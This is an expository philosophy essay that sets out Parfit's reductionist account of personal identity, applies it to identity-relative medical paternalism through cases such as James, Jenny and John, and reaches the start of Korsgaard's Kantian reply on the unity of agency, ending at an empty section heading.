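# Unity of agency and personal identity: Korsgaard's Kantian reply to Parfit

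## What makes someone the same person over time

Philosophers who study personal identity try to explain what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. Much of the early interest in this question came from hopes of a life after death, but it also bears on ordinary decisions. Suppose that Helen, at twenty, decides not to pay into a pension. She understands the figures and knows that she will be poor at seventy, but she would rather have the money now. Most people would say that the choice is hers to make, even though it will harm her later, because the money and the poverty are both hers. They are assuming that the woman of seventy is Helen in whatever sense matters to the choice.

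In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that personal identity over time involves less than people suppose, and that recognizing this should change some of their views about what is rational and what is right. Five years later, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard replied that even if he is right about the metaphysics, a person still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent over time. She builds on Immanuel Kant's distinction between the theoretical and practical standpoints. People take the theoretical standpoint when they treat actions, including their own, as events to explain and predict, and the practical standpoint when they treat them as choices to make and justify. An economist forecasting how many twenty-year-olds will skip their pensions takes the theoretical standpoint towards Helen, but Helen has to take the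 practical standpoint when she decides whether to sign up for one.

A law that forced her to save would be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines paternalism as interference by a state or an individual with another person, against her will, on the ground that it will leave her better off or protect her from harm. Familiar examples are compulsory seat belts and a doctor keeping bad news from a patient. The definition assumes that the person interfered with is also the person protected, and Parfit's defence of some such interference starts from doubts about this assumption.

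### Numerical identity and the further fact

Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did yesterday, but it is numerically identical with yesterday's ball because it is the same ball. Parfit uses this example because people confuse the two kinds of sameness when they talk about each other. A man's friends may say that he is "not the same person" since his accident. They mean that his character has changed, which can be true of him only if he is still numerically the same man. The philosophical dispute is about numerical identity, which people normally have in mind when they wonder whether they will be alive next year.

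Parfit divides the answers into reductionist and non-reductionist views. Reductionists hold that a person's continued existence consists only in more particular physical and psychological facts. A brain and body keep going, and thoughts, memories and intentions follow one another in certain ways. In principle, someone could describe all of these facts without saying that they belong to a single person. Reductionists differ over which facts count. The Physical Criterion requires enough of the brain to survive as the brain of a living person, while the Psychological Criterion requires the mental life to continue. Non-reductionists believe that identity involves a further fact. Some, following Descartes, believe in a soul or ego that exists separately from brain, body and experiences. Others reject this but still take identity to be a deep fact over and above all the physical and psychological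 connections. On the usual understanding, the further fact is all or nothing, so any future person either is Helen or is not.

Parfit offers a way to tell which camp one belongs to. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members form a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or started a new one just like it? If the old rules didn't cover revival, the question may have no answer. This puzzles nobody, because anyone who knows who met whom, when, and under what rules knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty. A Reductionist about persons must accept that "Am I about to die?" could also be empty in some imaginable case where only part of a brain or a mental life carries on. Few people find that easy to believe. In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit took such reactions as a sign that many people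 who think they reject the further fact still believe in it at some level.

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century accept some psychological account of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry. Their main rivals are animalists, who say that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Animalists can point out that each of us seems to have once been a foetus with no mental life for ours to continue. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 19 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a biological view.

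### Links that fade and a chain that holds

Psychological accounts go back to John Locke, who tied identity to memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an old objection with a student who becomes a lawyer. Suppose Helen is that student. At twenty she pays a library fine. At forty-five she is a lawyer and remembers paying it. At seventy she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. If identity consisted in memory, the woman of seventy would be the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the student, but the woman of seventy would not be the student. That is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

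Parfit repairs the account with two definitions. Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct psychological connections, such as a memory of an experience, the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or a belief, desire or trait that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, since thousands of links may hold between two times, or only one. The degree depends on the number of links, not on how vivid a memory is, and *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) compares it to the number of strings in a rope. Connectedness is strong when the number of links that hold over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

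Some invented figures show the difference between continuity and connectedness. Suppose a thousand links normally carry over from one day to the next, so that strong connectedness needs at least five hundred. Helen has that many from each day to the next throughout her adult life. Between the ages of twenty and forty-five, perhaps two hundred links survive, including her memory of the fine and her ambition to practise law, which she has carried out. Perhaps two hundred also survive between forty-five and seventy, but most are different, such as those involving old cases, colleagues and political opinions she formed in middle age. Between twenty and seventy there may be only ten, including a quick temper and a dislike of the sea. Continuity still holds across the fifty years because each day is strongly connected to the next, even though almost no connectedness remains between Helen at twenty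 and Helen at seventy.

Strong connectedness is not transitive, so identity cannot consist in it. Identity can consist in continuity, provided that only one later person is continuous with the earlier one, a condition needed for cases in which a person divides. But connectedness still matters. Parfit imagines learning that in two days he will remember only the experiences he has tomorrow. His memory would still be continuous from day to day, but nearly everyone would regard this as a grave loss. They would say the same of losing all their loves and aims, even gradually and naturally. Parfit knows of no argument for ranking either relation above the other. He calls the two together Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause, and he thinks that any cause counts as the right kind.

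When connectedness has weakened a great deal, people sometimes say "it was not I who did that, but an earlier self". Parfit thought this quite natural for a Reductionist. Historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon and Medieval England, and a person's life can be described in the same way as a history of "successive selves". He later illustrated the phrase with imaginary people whose bodies last for ever but whose memories, plans and traits last about five hundred years. If one of them mentions having once explored the Himalayas, listeners cannot tell from this whether the speaker remembers it or still has anything of the explorer's character. Parfit also warned against taking the phrase too literally. It suits a life with a sharp break in it, but where links fade smoothly it is better to speak directly of degrees. Helen at seventy is the same human being as the student, but it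 can be useful to mention her separately, as a future self, because so little connects the two.

### Teletransportation

To find out which relation people care about, Parfit invents cases in which relations that usually occur together do not. In one, a traveller enters a booth on Earth, where a scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. Three minutes later the signal reaches Mars, where a machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The man who wakes there seems to remember pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. On the Physical Criterion, the traveller is dead and someone exactly like him is on Mars. On the Psychological Criterion, if any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough, the traveller has made a fast journey.

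In the second story, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body intact but damages his heart, so he can expect to die within days. His Replica is healthy on Mars, talks to him over a video link, and promises to look after his family and finish his book. They are plainly two people, because if one is pinched, the other feels nothing. But the Replica is just as continuous with the man who pressed the button as the person who arrived on Mars was in the first story. Parfit concludes that dying while one's Replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

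W. V. Quine had already objected to this method, arguing that words such as "same person" have no logical force beyond the needs that shaped them. Parfit answers that the cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not about words. That seems a fair defence of considering such cases, but it gives no reason to accept his verdict on the scanner case. A reader who thinks survival requires the same brain can reply that the old scanner was killing its passengers all along. The case of division is harder to dismiss this way, because the brain survives.

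### Division

People have survived strokes and injuries that put a whole hemisphere of the brain out of action, so it seems that someone could survive with half a brain. It also seems that he could survive having his brain moved into another body. If both are true, he could survive having half of his brain moved while the other half was destroyed. Parfit then imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each brother's body. Two men wake up, and each has Parfit's character, seems to remember living his life, and believes that he is Parfit.

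The example assumes that either half of this particular brain can sustain a full mental life, and that surgeons could divide the lower brain without damage. Parfit grants that such a division will probably never be possible, but he regards the obstacle as merely technical. One stream of consciousness has already split into two in split-brain patients, although this might have seemed impossible in principle.

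The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two men Lefty and Righty. There are four possible answers to the question of what has happened to the original man.

- He survives as neither. But he would have survived had only one transplant worked, and, as Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
- He survives as Lefty alone. Nothing about Lefty's half of the brain, or about Lefty, could make this true of him and false of Righty.
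- He survives as Righty alone, to which the same objection applies.
- He survives as both. Lefty and Righty could live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet after many years and play tennis without recognising each other. To call them one person, or two people who together make up a third, is to stretch the concept of a person too far.

A believer in Cartesian egos can insist that one of these answers is true, since the ego must have gone somewhere or nowhere. But nobody could discover which, not even Lefty and Righty, who would each be equally sure of being Parfit. A Reductionist thinks there is nothing to discover, because the four answers all describe the same outcome, in which two people exist and each is fully continuous with the original. Parfit thinks the first answer is the best description, because one thing cannot be identical with two and picking either would be arbitrary.

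So on the best description he ceases to exist. Should he dread the operation as he would dread death? Parfit argues that he should not, and puts the reasoning into a formula:

PI = R + U

Personal identity requires Relation R to hold uniquely, that is, to only one future person. If Righty's transplant had failed, R would have held only between Parfit and Lefty, and Lefty would have been Parfit. Because it succeeded, R also holds between Parfit and Righty, so Lefty is someone else. But the relation between Parfit and Lefty is the same as it would have been if Righty had never existed. If that relation was worth having when it was unique, it must keep most of its worth when it is not. Division would bring some nuisances, since both men would want to write the same book and the woman who loves Parfit could not give each of them her undivided attention. These are nowhere near as bad as dying,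 and Parfit compares someone who fears division as death to someone who thinks a drug that doubles his remaining years would kill him. So what matters in survival is Relation R, not identity.

The argument depends on the premise that what matters most is the intrinsic nature of the relation between a person and a later one, regardless of who else exists. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion can be resisted. David Lewis held that Lefty and Righty were two people all along who shared one body until the operation, in which case neither loses his identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists recent defenders of the importance of identity, including Trenton Merricks in 2022.

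Helen's case is the reverse of division. When Parfit divides, he is fully connected to each successor but identical to neither, whereas Helen at seventy is numerically the same person as the student who skipped her pension but has lost most of her connectedness to that student. Division alone therefore proves nothing about her. The argument also needs the claim that connectedness, and not just continuity, is part of what matters, which is why the example of the lost memories is so important. If that claim is right, "but it will still be you" does not fully answer a twenty-year-old who asks why she should care.

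### Sidgwick's question

Utilitarians are often asked why anyone should give up her own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it just as reasonable to ask egoists, for whom the rational aim is one's own greatest happiness, why anyone should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in the future. The question is hardest for those who agree with David Hume that the permanent "I" is a fiction and that there is only a series of feelings. Why should "one part of the series of feelings" care about another part of the same series any more than about a different series? Sidgwick did not pursue the question, because common sense sees no need to give people reasons for pursuing their own interest.

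In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) explains the parallel by pointing out that every choice is made at a particular time as well as by a particular person. If a person may ask why she should make sacrifices for others, then a "momentary self" may ask why it should make sacrifices for the future selves who will replace it. An obvious reply is that pain next year will feel just as bad as pain today, but Chappell adds that the egoist cannot rely on this reply because other people's pain feels just as bad too.

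Parfit quotes Sidgwick's question at the start of his chapter on identity and rationality. Some philosophers think it has no good answer if there is no further fact. Richard Swinburne, who believes in the further fact, says that without it we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. John Perry, a Reductionist, holds that the mere fact that a future pain will be one's own gives one no extra reason to prevent it. The Extreme Claim is Parfit's name for the view that Reductionism leaves us with no reason for special concern about our own futures. He reports that his concern for his own future shrank when he became a Reductionist, though he still cared far more about it than about a stranger's. He put no weight on this as evidence, because natural selection would have favoured animals that look after their own futures, so people would feel this concern whether or not they had any reason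 to.

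## Parfit's case for protecting a future self from present choices

If the Extreme Claim were true, Helen at twenty would have no special reason to worry about being poor at seventy. Parfit thought a Reductionist could reasonably accept this. But a Reductionist could just as reasonably say that Relation R gives people reason to care specially about their own futures, and Parfit had found no argument that refuted either view. His case for protecting future selves requires only the milder view. He first considers how much Helen must care about her old age, and then what other people may force her to do about it.

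### Caring less about a distant future

According to the Self-interest Theory, a rational person aims at whatever will make her own life as a whole go best. Parfit takes the theory to depend on a requirement of equal concern, under which a rational person cares equally about every part of her future. Helen may therefore give less weight to poverty at seventy because she might die at sixty, but not merely because seventy is fifty years away.

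Parfit assumes, for the sake of argument, that distance in time is no reason to care less. But very little connectedness will remain between Helen now and herself at seventy. If connectedness is one of the two relations that give her reason to care about her future, then one of her grounds for caring will hold to a much lower degree, and Parfit concludes that it cannot be irrational for her to care less. The result is a discount rate for weakening connectedness. Unlike a discount rate for time, it hardly applies to the near future, because a person is connected to herself next month about as closely as to herself tomorrow, but it can be large over forty years.

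Parfit had once defended this with the principle that when an important relation holds to a different degree, it is not irrational to think that its importance differs too. Shelly Kagan pointed out that this begs the question, since an opponent can say that connectedness in ordinary lives is an exception. Parfit agreed and relied on comparisons instead. Friendship, indebtedness and complicity all seem to matter less when they are weaker, and he says that nobody can defensibly deny that the same is true of connectedness. The comparisons don't establish that much, because someone can still hold that a normal life never loses enough connectedness to make a difference.

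Parfit accepts the obvious reply that every part of Helen's future is equally hers, but he thinks it trivial. If "relative" means anyone with whom one shares an ancestor, then a man's distant cousins, and even the birds outside his window, are as much his relatives as his children are. That does not entitle the cousins to equal shares of his estate.

Suppose that a choice brings a benefit of 10 now and a burden of 30 in forty years, and that the person choosing discounts her concern for herself at that distance to 0.25 of its full weight. To her the burden counts as 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so she goes ahead. She would do the same at any weight below one third. An impartial judge counts the burden in full and sees a net loss of 20. If the burden were due next month, her weight would be close to 1 and she would refuse. She can therefore consistently be careful about next month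 and reckless about old age.

Parfit gives no formula for turning connectedness into a weight. He admits that a self-interest theory revised to allow the discount would have to explain when the rate is too steep, and he counts this as a weakness of the revised theory. The 0.25 in the example might be irrational, but his account gives no way to determine this.

### From imprudence to coercion

Parfit's example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that this may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. On the old theory, the boy is a fool. On the revised theory, he may not be irrational, yet Parfit is sure that great imprudence deserves criticism. He argues that calling it "imprudent" is not enough, because if imprudence need not be irrational, the word will be merely descriptive for many people. He compares the word "unchaste", which stopped being a criticism for people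 who no longer saw anything wrong with unchastity.

So Parfit proposes that morality should cover the cases that the theory of rationality no longer covers. This could rest on a principle of beneficence, on which the boy acts wrongly because he increases total suffering, and it is no excuse that the extra suffering will be his own. Or it could rest on special obligations like those people have to their parents, children or patients, since a person also has a special relation to his future self. Parfit thinks that talk of successive selves makes either proposal easier to accept. The boy does not identify with the man he will become, and feels about him much as he feels about the aged parents of his friends. He should not expose anyone, including this man, to the risk of a painful early death. "Like future generations, future selves have no vote", Parfit writes, so their interests need protection.

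Parfit's last step is about whether other people should intervene. When others stop a person from acting irrationally, she can answer that it is her own affair. Parfit grants that this answer has some force, because people do not think they have a general right to prevent irrationality. But they do think they have a right, and often a duty, to prevent serious wrongdoing. So if great imprudence is seriously wrong, others ought to prevent it, even by coercion. In his view, autonomy does not give anyone a right to do herself great harm for no good reason.

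Parfit does not rebut two familiar objections, that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders are in a worse position to know that something is a mistake. He does not weigh these against his argument, so he never says how often coercion would be right.

The argument is easiest to resist where it moves from rationality to morality. Someone persuaded that the boy is not irrational could conclude that nobody has grounds to criticise him. Parfit simply starts from the conviction, which most people probably share, that the boy's conduct is open to serious criticism. A harder problem is that Reductionism removes one criticism of the boy but does not supply the new one. If he acts wrongly because he adds to the world's suffering, then it would be equally wrong to cause himself the same suffering next week. If he acts wrongly because he has a special obligation to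 his future self, that obligation ought to weaken along with the relation it rests on, as obligations between friends tend to do when the friends grow apart. It would then be weakest towards the distant self whom Parfit wants to protect.

The example is also complicated because the boy's first cigarette is not enough to kill the patient of sixty-five. The man of thirty and the man of forty-five have to go on smoking, and they are closer to the patient than the boy is. The boy harms the patient mainly by giving these men an addiction.

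### James, Jenny and John

Parfit's remarks on paternalism are very short. In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (2023), the medical ethicist Wilkinson turns them into a rule that a doctor might use. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows power to be used against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The principle therefore excludes hard paternalism, which is overriding a competent adult's informed choice for that adult's own good. According to *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023), a commentary on Wilkinson's article, defenders of paternalism in medicine have usually denied either that autonomy should always win or that the patient's decision was really autonomous. Wilkinson does neither, and he stipulates that his patients understand the facts, can weigh them,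 and have no disorder that affects their reasoning.

James is in his late fifties and in poor health. Two people close to him have died of COVID-19, but he refuses the vaccine because he believes it contains a tracking microchip. Jenny is expecting her first child, which is lying sideways in the womb, so a home birth would be very dangerous for both of them. After taking part in an online forum, she plans to give birth at home, far from the hospital, with no professional present. John is a healthy man of fifty. In his twenties, a novel inspired him to make decisions by rolling dice, which is how he came to sign an advance directive refusing resuscitation. He gave up the dice long ago but never revisited the directive, and now he has collapsed at a party.

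Many doctors would try hard to change such patients' minds and then respect their decisions. Wilkinson then alters the cases so that someone else decides for each patient. James has an intellectual disability and cannot speak, and his mother Mary refuses the vaccine for him because of the microchips. Jenny has severe agoraphobia and lacks the capacity to decide, and a judge, Michelle, who has been reading the same kind of forum, orders a birth without medical help. John's husband Michael rolls a die at the party and asks the guests not to call an ambulance. Everyone would want these decisions overruled. The two objections that Parfit left standing do not justify what Mary, Michelle or Michael decides, since nobody thinks that James should die so that his mother can learn from her mistake. Wilkinson doubts that these cases differ so sharply from the originals.

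He considers two principles that would close the gap.

- *Time-neutral paternalism*: others should prevent a person from doing to herself, in the near or the distant future, whatever it would be wrong for her to do to other people.
- *Identity-relative paternalism*: others should prevent this only where the harm will fall on a future self to whom her psychological connections have weakened.

All three refusals are objectionable under time-neutral paternalism, but identity-relative paternalism distinguishes between them. The James who may fall ill in a few weeks is closely connected to the James who refuses, so there is little case for interfering. John is decades away from the young man with the dice, so the case is much stronger. Wilkinson places Jenny in between because only a short time will pass, but becoming a parent or losing a child can transform what someone values. He cites a mother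 whose baby died after a planned birth of this kind and who later said that she had brainwashed herself with the internet.

Jenny's place on the scale is doubtful if connectedness depends on the number of links, as it does in Parfit's definition. A week after the birth she will still have nearly all her memories, habits and opinions. A few commitments that matter to her more than most of the rest may have changed, but these changes would barely affect the number of links. Wilkinson can point out that Parfit spoke of an "earlier self" after a significant change of character or ideals. But to apply this to Jenny, Wilkinson needs to weigh the links by their importance as well as count them.

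John's case is the most persuasive, but it has a feature unrelated to Reductionism. He is unconscious and has made no new decision about resuscitation at fifty, so anyone who ignores the directive is overriding only a choice he made in his twenties. Wilkinson suggests that old directives should stop being binding if nobody has reviewed them and should instead count as evidence of what the patient once wanted, which someone who believes in souls could also accept. Dementia makes conflicts between earlier and later wishes much harder to resolve, because the later patient may no longer be able to decide.

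### Why distance should matter

Wilkinson points out that Reductionism does not itself supply a moral reason to intervene. He says the moral reasons against causing suffering are the same whenever the suffering comes. The prudential reason, a person's reason to avoid harm for her own sake, weakens as connectedness declines. Both kinds of reason count against harm in the near future. When the harm is distant, the prudential reason may have faded, and Reductionism then "unmasks", in his word, the moral reason that was there all along.

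This explains how the boy's smoking can be a moral matter, but not yet why James should be left alone, since the moral reason applies to him too. Wilkinson draws on Sidgwick, who thought that reason cannot decide between what is best for oneself and what is best impartially when the two conflict. In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit replied that the two can be compared, though only imprecisely. Often a person has sufficient reason to act either way, but a strong impartial reason can outweigh a weak personal one. For example, a passer-by has more reason to save a drowning child than to save his expensive suit. Wilkinson applies this to the patients. James thinks that the vaccine would be bad for him, and his judgement about his own good deserves deference while he is still closely connected to the person who will bear the consequences. As that connection weakens, the impartial reasons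 can outweigh the personal ones.

Wilkinson observes that James's prudential reasons really favour the vaccine, and that they conflict with the moral reasons only from James's mistaken point of view. So when the harm is near, James is acting against strong reasons of both kinds, and we would expect the case for stopping him to be stronger than the case for stopping John. To reach the opposite result, Wilkinson needs to claim that a person has more authority over a future self the closer she is to it. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the claim that her reason to avoid harming a future self weakens as that self becomes more distant.

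Armitage (2023), in *Should GPs be identity relative paternalists?*, shows how strange the result can look in general practice. Maggie, who is sixty-five, has symptoms of an inflamed artery that can cause blindness. She refuses steroids because they might make her gain weight, and soon goes permanently blind. Donna, a heavy smoker of thirty-one, refuses cervical screening because she expects it to be uncomfortable, and eighteen months later she has advanced cancer. Alan, who is twenty-three and smokes forty cigarettes a day, turns down a stop-smoking programme and dies of lung cancer thirty-five years later. On the identity-relative view, the doctor has the strongest case for overruling Alan and the weakest for overruling Maggie. Yet a doctor who simply wanted to protect her patients would intervene with Maggie first, because Maggie's harm is almost certain and about to happen, while Alan's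 is neither.

Parfit is not committed to this ranking. In his account, Maggie's choice can still be irrational, since her connection to her future self is not weak enough to excuse it, and preventing irrational action already gives some justification for coercion. Her choice would also be wrong on his impartial principle. Time-neutral paternalism avoids the odd ranking too, but it gives up Mill's protection for all self-harming choices, whether the harm is near or distant.

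### How far doctors could go

Even harm to another person does not justify every kind of interference. Suppose Abel needs a new liver, and his brother Cain is the only suitable living donor but refuses. Wilkinson thinks Cain ought perhaps to be more generous, but that nobody may cut him open to save Abel. He therefore revises his principle, and the final version is that others should prevent a person from doing to a weakly connected future self what they could justifiably prevent her from doing to someone else.

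This rules out a forced caesarean for Jenny, because surgeons may not operate on one person against her will for the sake of another. It could allow milder measures. If a state may require vaccination to protect other people, Wilkinson thinks it might also require a vaccine against a virus that can cause cervical cancer many years later, though James remains free to decline his vaccine. Doctors might refuse to perform a procedure that would harm the patient's distant future self, as they would if it harmed a third party.

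Surprisingly, the principle may give more reason to protect James from a disabling illness than from a fatal one. If he survives COVID-19 with brain damage, there will be a distant James whose condition results from the refusal, but if he dies, there will never be a distant James for anyone to have harmed. Wilkinson accepts this, and adds that the principle would not support a ban on assisted suicide even where the doctor believes that the patient's life would be worth living. To the objection that vaccination gives a distant James the chance to exist, Wilkinson replies that this would benefit him, but that withholding it harms nobody, because without it he never exists.

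A related puzzle arises if a disastrous birth turns Jenny into someone very different. This later self would not have existed if Jenny had gone to hospital, so it is unclear how the choice can have harmed her. Parfit raised the same question about children whose existence depends on their parents' choices, and called it the non-identity problem. Wilkinson answers that the two Jennys are continuous enough for the later one to say truly that she would have been better off if Jenny had gone to hospital. A child whose parents could only have had a different child instead cannot say this. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on the closeness of the two Jennys, while the argument for intervening relies on their distance. Both may hold, because the relation comes in degrees, but the closer the two Jennys are, the less the choice resembles harm to someone else.

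Wilkinson concludes only that the ethical case for protecting future selves is stronger than people often recognise, not that interference is usually right. He accepts that officials and doctors make mistakes and can abuse their powers, but points out that people also make mistakes about their own futures, and he compares neglect of one's old age to a form of elder abuse. Near and distant selves have no clear boundary between them, but he thinks the case survives this, since Mill's principle also requires judgements of degree about how much harm to others justifies interference.

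### Whether it is still paternalism

Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, poses a dilemma for Parfit. If the present and future selves are different individuals, interference may be permissible, but it protects one individual from another and so is not paternalistic. If they are the same individual, interference is paternalistic, but Parfit cannot justify it on the grounds that the selves are distinct.

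Part of this is a question of labels, which Wilkinson had anticipated. He says that a Reductionist could also conclude that what people call hard paternalism is sometimes not paternalism. A doctor deciding whether she may overrule a patient will not care much which word applies. Saunders himself notes that Wilkinson can also appeal to Parfit's view that there may be nothing more to know once we know which connections hold.

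But in almost every real case, even a Reductionist can answer the question of identity. Alan at fifty-eight is continuous with Alan at twenty-three and with nobody else, so on Parfit's own account he is the same person. If Mill's principle is about persons, Alan harms only himself. Wilkinson must therefore also claim that the distinction between self and others mattered only because it usually coincides with differences in connectedness. A liberal may think it mattered for another reason, for instance because each adult has one life and is responsible for how it goes.

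The comparison cases are open to a separate objection. Mary, Michelle and Michael are deciding for a person who cannot decide, rather than injuring someone while going about their own business, and a court would overrule them because they do that job badly. The cases therefore show how we limit surrogates, who are there to serve the patient's interests and have no authority to be reckless with them. They do not show that James harms another person when he refuses a vaccine for himself. To make the comparison work, Wilkinson would have to say that James is a kind of surrogate for his later self. But the later James, unlike the man who cannot speak, will be able to decide for himself when the time comes, although by then it may be too late.

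### What people may do to themselves

Hardly anyone objects to some of the things people do to their future selves, even though doing them to others would be wrong. Armitage notes the worry that Wilkinson's principle might forbid altruistic sacrifice such as living organ donation. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger takes on the risks of surgery and a somewhat higher chance of kidney failure much later in life. Nobody may take a kidney from one person to save another. If the donor's older self is enough like another person, it is hard to see why the donor may take a kidney from her.

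Wilkinson's principle covers only the later risk of the donation, because the operation and its immediate dangers fall on someone closely connected to the donor. That later risk is still a problem even though the donation saves a life, since saving Abel's life does not entitle anyone to Cain's liver. Anyone who gives the natural defence, that the donor may give away the kidney because it is hers now and later, treats the old woman's health as something the young woman may put at risk, which a Parfitian paternalist was supposed to deny.

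*Are Prudential Reasons Just Moral Reasons?* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, supports the same conclusion with smaller examples, such as people who keep sugary snacks out of the house because they know they will overeat, or who sign up for a gym class that is deliberately hard to leave. They manage their future selves as they might manage an unruly child. Treating another adult this way would normally be insulting, but most people think it sensible when they do it to themselves. So if prudence is a branch of morality towards others, as Parfit suggests, its rules must be unusually permissive.

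Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, argues that the principle breaks down whenever both options carry risks. An oboist has an illness that will destroy her hearing and the use of her hands and kill her within the year. A drug would slow the loss but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may later wish she had kept those months for her family. If she refuses it, she may find the remaining time joyless without music. Either choice could harm a later self who has the opposite priority. Schantz concludes that others would be justified both in preventing her from taking the drug and in preventing her from refusing it.

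The contradiction arises only if each possible harm is enough to settle what others should do. Wilkinson speaks of stronger and weaker reasons, and a person can coherently have reasons on both sides. One reversed priority a few months later also probably doesn't weaken the oboist's connectedness by much. Schantz's more lasting point is that regret is hard to predict. A defender of the principle could compare how likely and how serious each regret would be, but she would need to know how illness will change someone's values, and people who recover from the same illness may come to value their independence more or less than before. The prediction is easier for the smoking boy, because he is unlikely to welcome lung cancer whatever he comes to value.

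### Who owns a future self

The donor and the dieter both seem to treat their future selves as their own. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, addresses this thought in a reply to Michael Cholbi. Cholbi holds that paternalism is wrong because it intrudes on a person's rational agency in ways that imply she is inferior. He thinks the worst intrusions affect her power to recognise what is worth pursuing, because they interfere most with who she is. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants to save her adult child from the same addiction. She could forcibly keep the child from drinking, make drink seem less attractive, or censor the child's surroundings so thoroughly that drinking never seems worth choosing. Cholbi thinks this last method needs the most justification.

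Van Oosterum disagrees. If the mother does nothing, in fifty years there may be someone with a failing liver and an impaired mind who is only weakly connected to the young adult who began to drink. Protecting that person looks much like protecting a third party and does not seem wrong, even if it means interfering with the power that Cholbi values most.

Van Oosterum treats weak connectedness as something that changes the strength of an existing reason, not as a separate reason to interfere. A half-price offer at a café similarly gives no reason to go there to someone who dislikes coffee, but it strengthens the reason of someone who likes it. The more a present choice harms a person and leaves her future self different from her, the weaker the reason against interfering becomes. This suits Parfit's argument better than talk of a new moral reason, because Reductionism always did more to weaken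 the case against paternalism than to strengthen the case for it. Van Oosterum also thinks that the reason against interfering is stronger the more important an end is to the person pursuing it, as with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion.

An opponent could say that the child owns all of her successive selves and is therefore entitled to shape them. Van Oosterum replies that every choice is made at a particular time. There may be a person over and above these temporary choosers, but that person never decides anything, and it is unfair to let the one choosing at twenty decide for everyone who comes later. If this describes choosing accurately, the young adult has no better claim to the drinker's liver than the mother has. But it treats a decision as the act of a self that exists only at one time, and Korsgaard denies that anyone making a decision can think of herself that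 way.

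## Korsgaard's argument that acting makes a person one

Van Oosterum pictures a person as a string of temporary choosers, each of whom decides things for those who come later. Korsgaard starts from the claim that a person is both an agent, who does things, and a subject of experiences, to whom things happen. She thinks utilitarians have focused mainly on the subject, who can be pleased or satisfied, and Kantians mainly on the agent. Parfit's examples are mostly about subjects, such as the smoking boy who will suffer at sixty-five and the man who wakes on Mars and seems to remember pressing the button. Korsgaard asks instead what a person has to assume about herself to decide anything.

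Korsgaard grants Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument and looks for practical reasons why Helen at twenty should regard herself as the same agent as Helen at seventy.

### One body and one chooser

Korsgaard begins by asking what makes someone one person at a single moment. At a given moment, Helen may be reading a leaflet about pensions, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty. She also has ambitions, friendships and vices that she isn't thinking about. If no Cartesian ego ties all this together, explaining what makes her one person at that moment is as hard as explaining what makes her one person over fifty years. Few people worry about unity at a single moment, so an answer that works there is worth trying for unity over time.

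Part of the answer is that people have to act. Korsgaard takes from Aristotle the idea that whatever moves us to act must be a single thing, because however many things a person wants to do, she does only one of them. She illustrates this with patients whose surgeons have cut the nerve fibres between the two hemispheres of the brain. One patient reached out to hug his wife with one hand and tried to shove her away with the other. If the two halves of your brain favoured different actions and each sent its own signals to your limbs, neither would achieve anything. Korsgaard says the halves must somehow reach a unanimous decision, because they have only one body to act with.

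The need to avoid collisions gives little support on its own to Korsgaard's claim that acting makes a person one. Two people in a rowing boat also have to agree on a direction, and they are still two people. Korsgaard can reply that they are a single agent for the trip, and that the halves of a brain, unlike the rowers, can never leave the body they share.

The other part of Korsgaard's answer concerns how choosing looks to the person who chooses. Helen wants to spend her money now, and she also wants not to be poor. A psychologist may predict that Helen will act on the stronger desire, but she cannot make up her mind by waiting to see which desire that is. When she deliberates, it is as if there were something over and above her desires, which is Helen, and which chooses between them. Korsgaard is describing how a person must think of herself while deciding, not claiming that an extra entity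 does the deciding. Helen needs reasons for acting on one desire rather than the other, so she needs some principle or way of choosing that she regards as her own. She may decide that the strength of a desire is a reason to act on it, but that is different from the stronger desire simply prevailing. According to Korsgaard, someone who identifies with such a principle is a law to herself, and is unified for that reason.

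A Reductionist could answer that Helen should use metaphysics to decide which future desires to treat as hers. Korsgaard objects that this moves from an "is" to an "ought" without justification. Whatever Helen learns about her deep identity with the woman of seventy, she still has to decide whether it gives that woman's needs any claim on her. Metaphysics may be a good guide, but someone has to show that it is, and Korsgaard thinks that neither Sidgwick nor Parfit has done so. This is slightly unfair to Parfit, who tries to show it through his comparisons with friendship and complicity. But in making them he assumes that Helen is related to her own future in roughly the way she is related to a friend, which Korsgaard goes on to deny.

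### One life to lead

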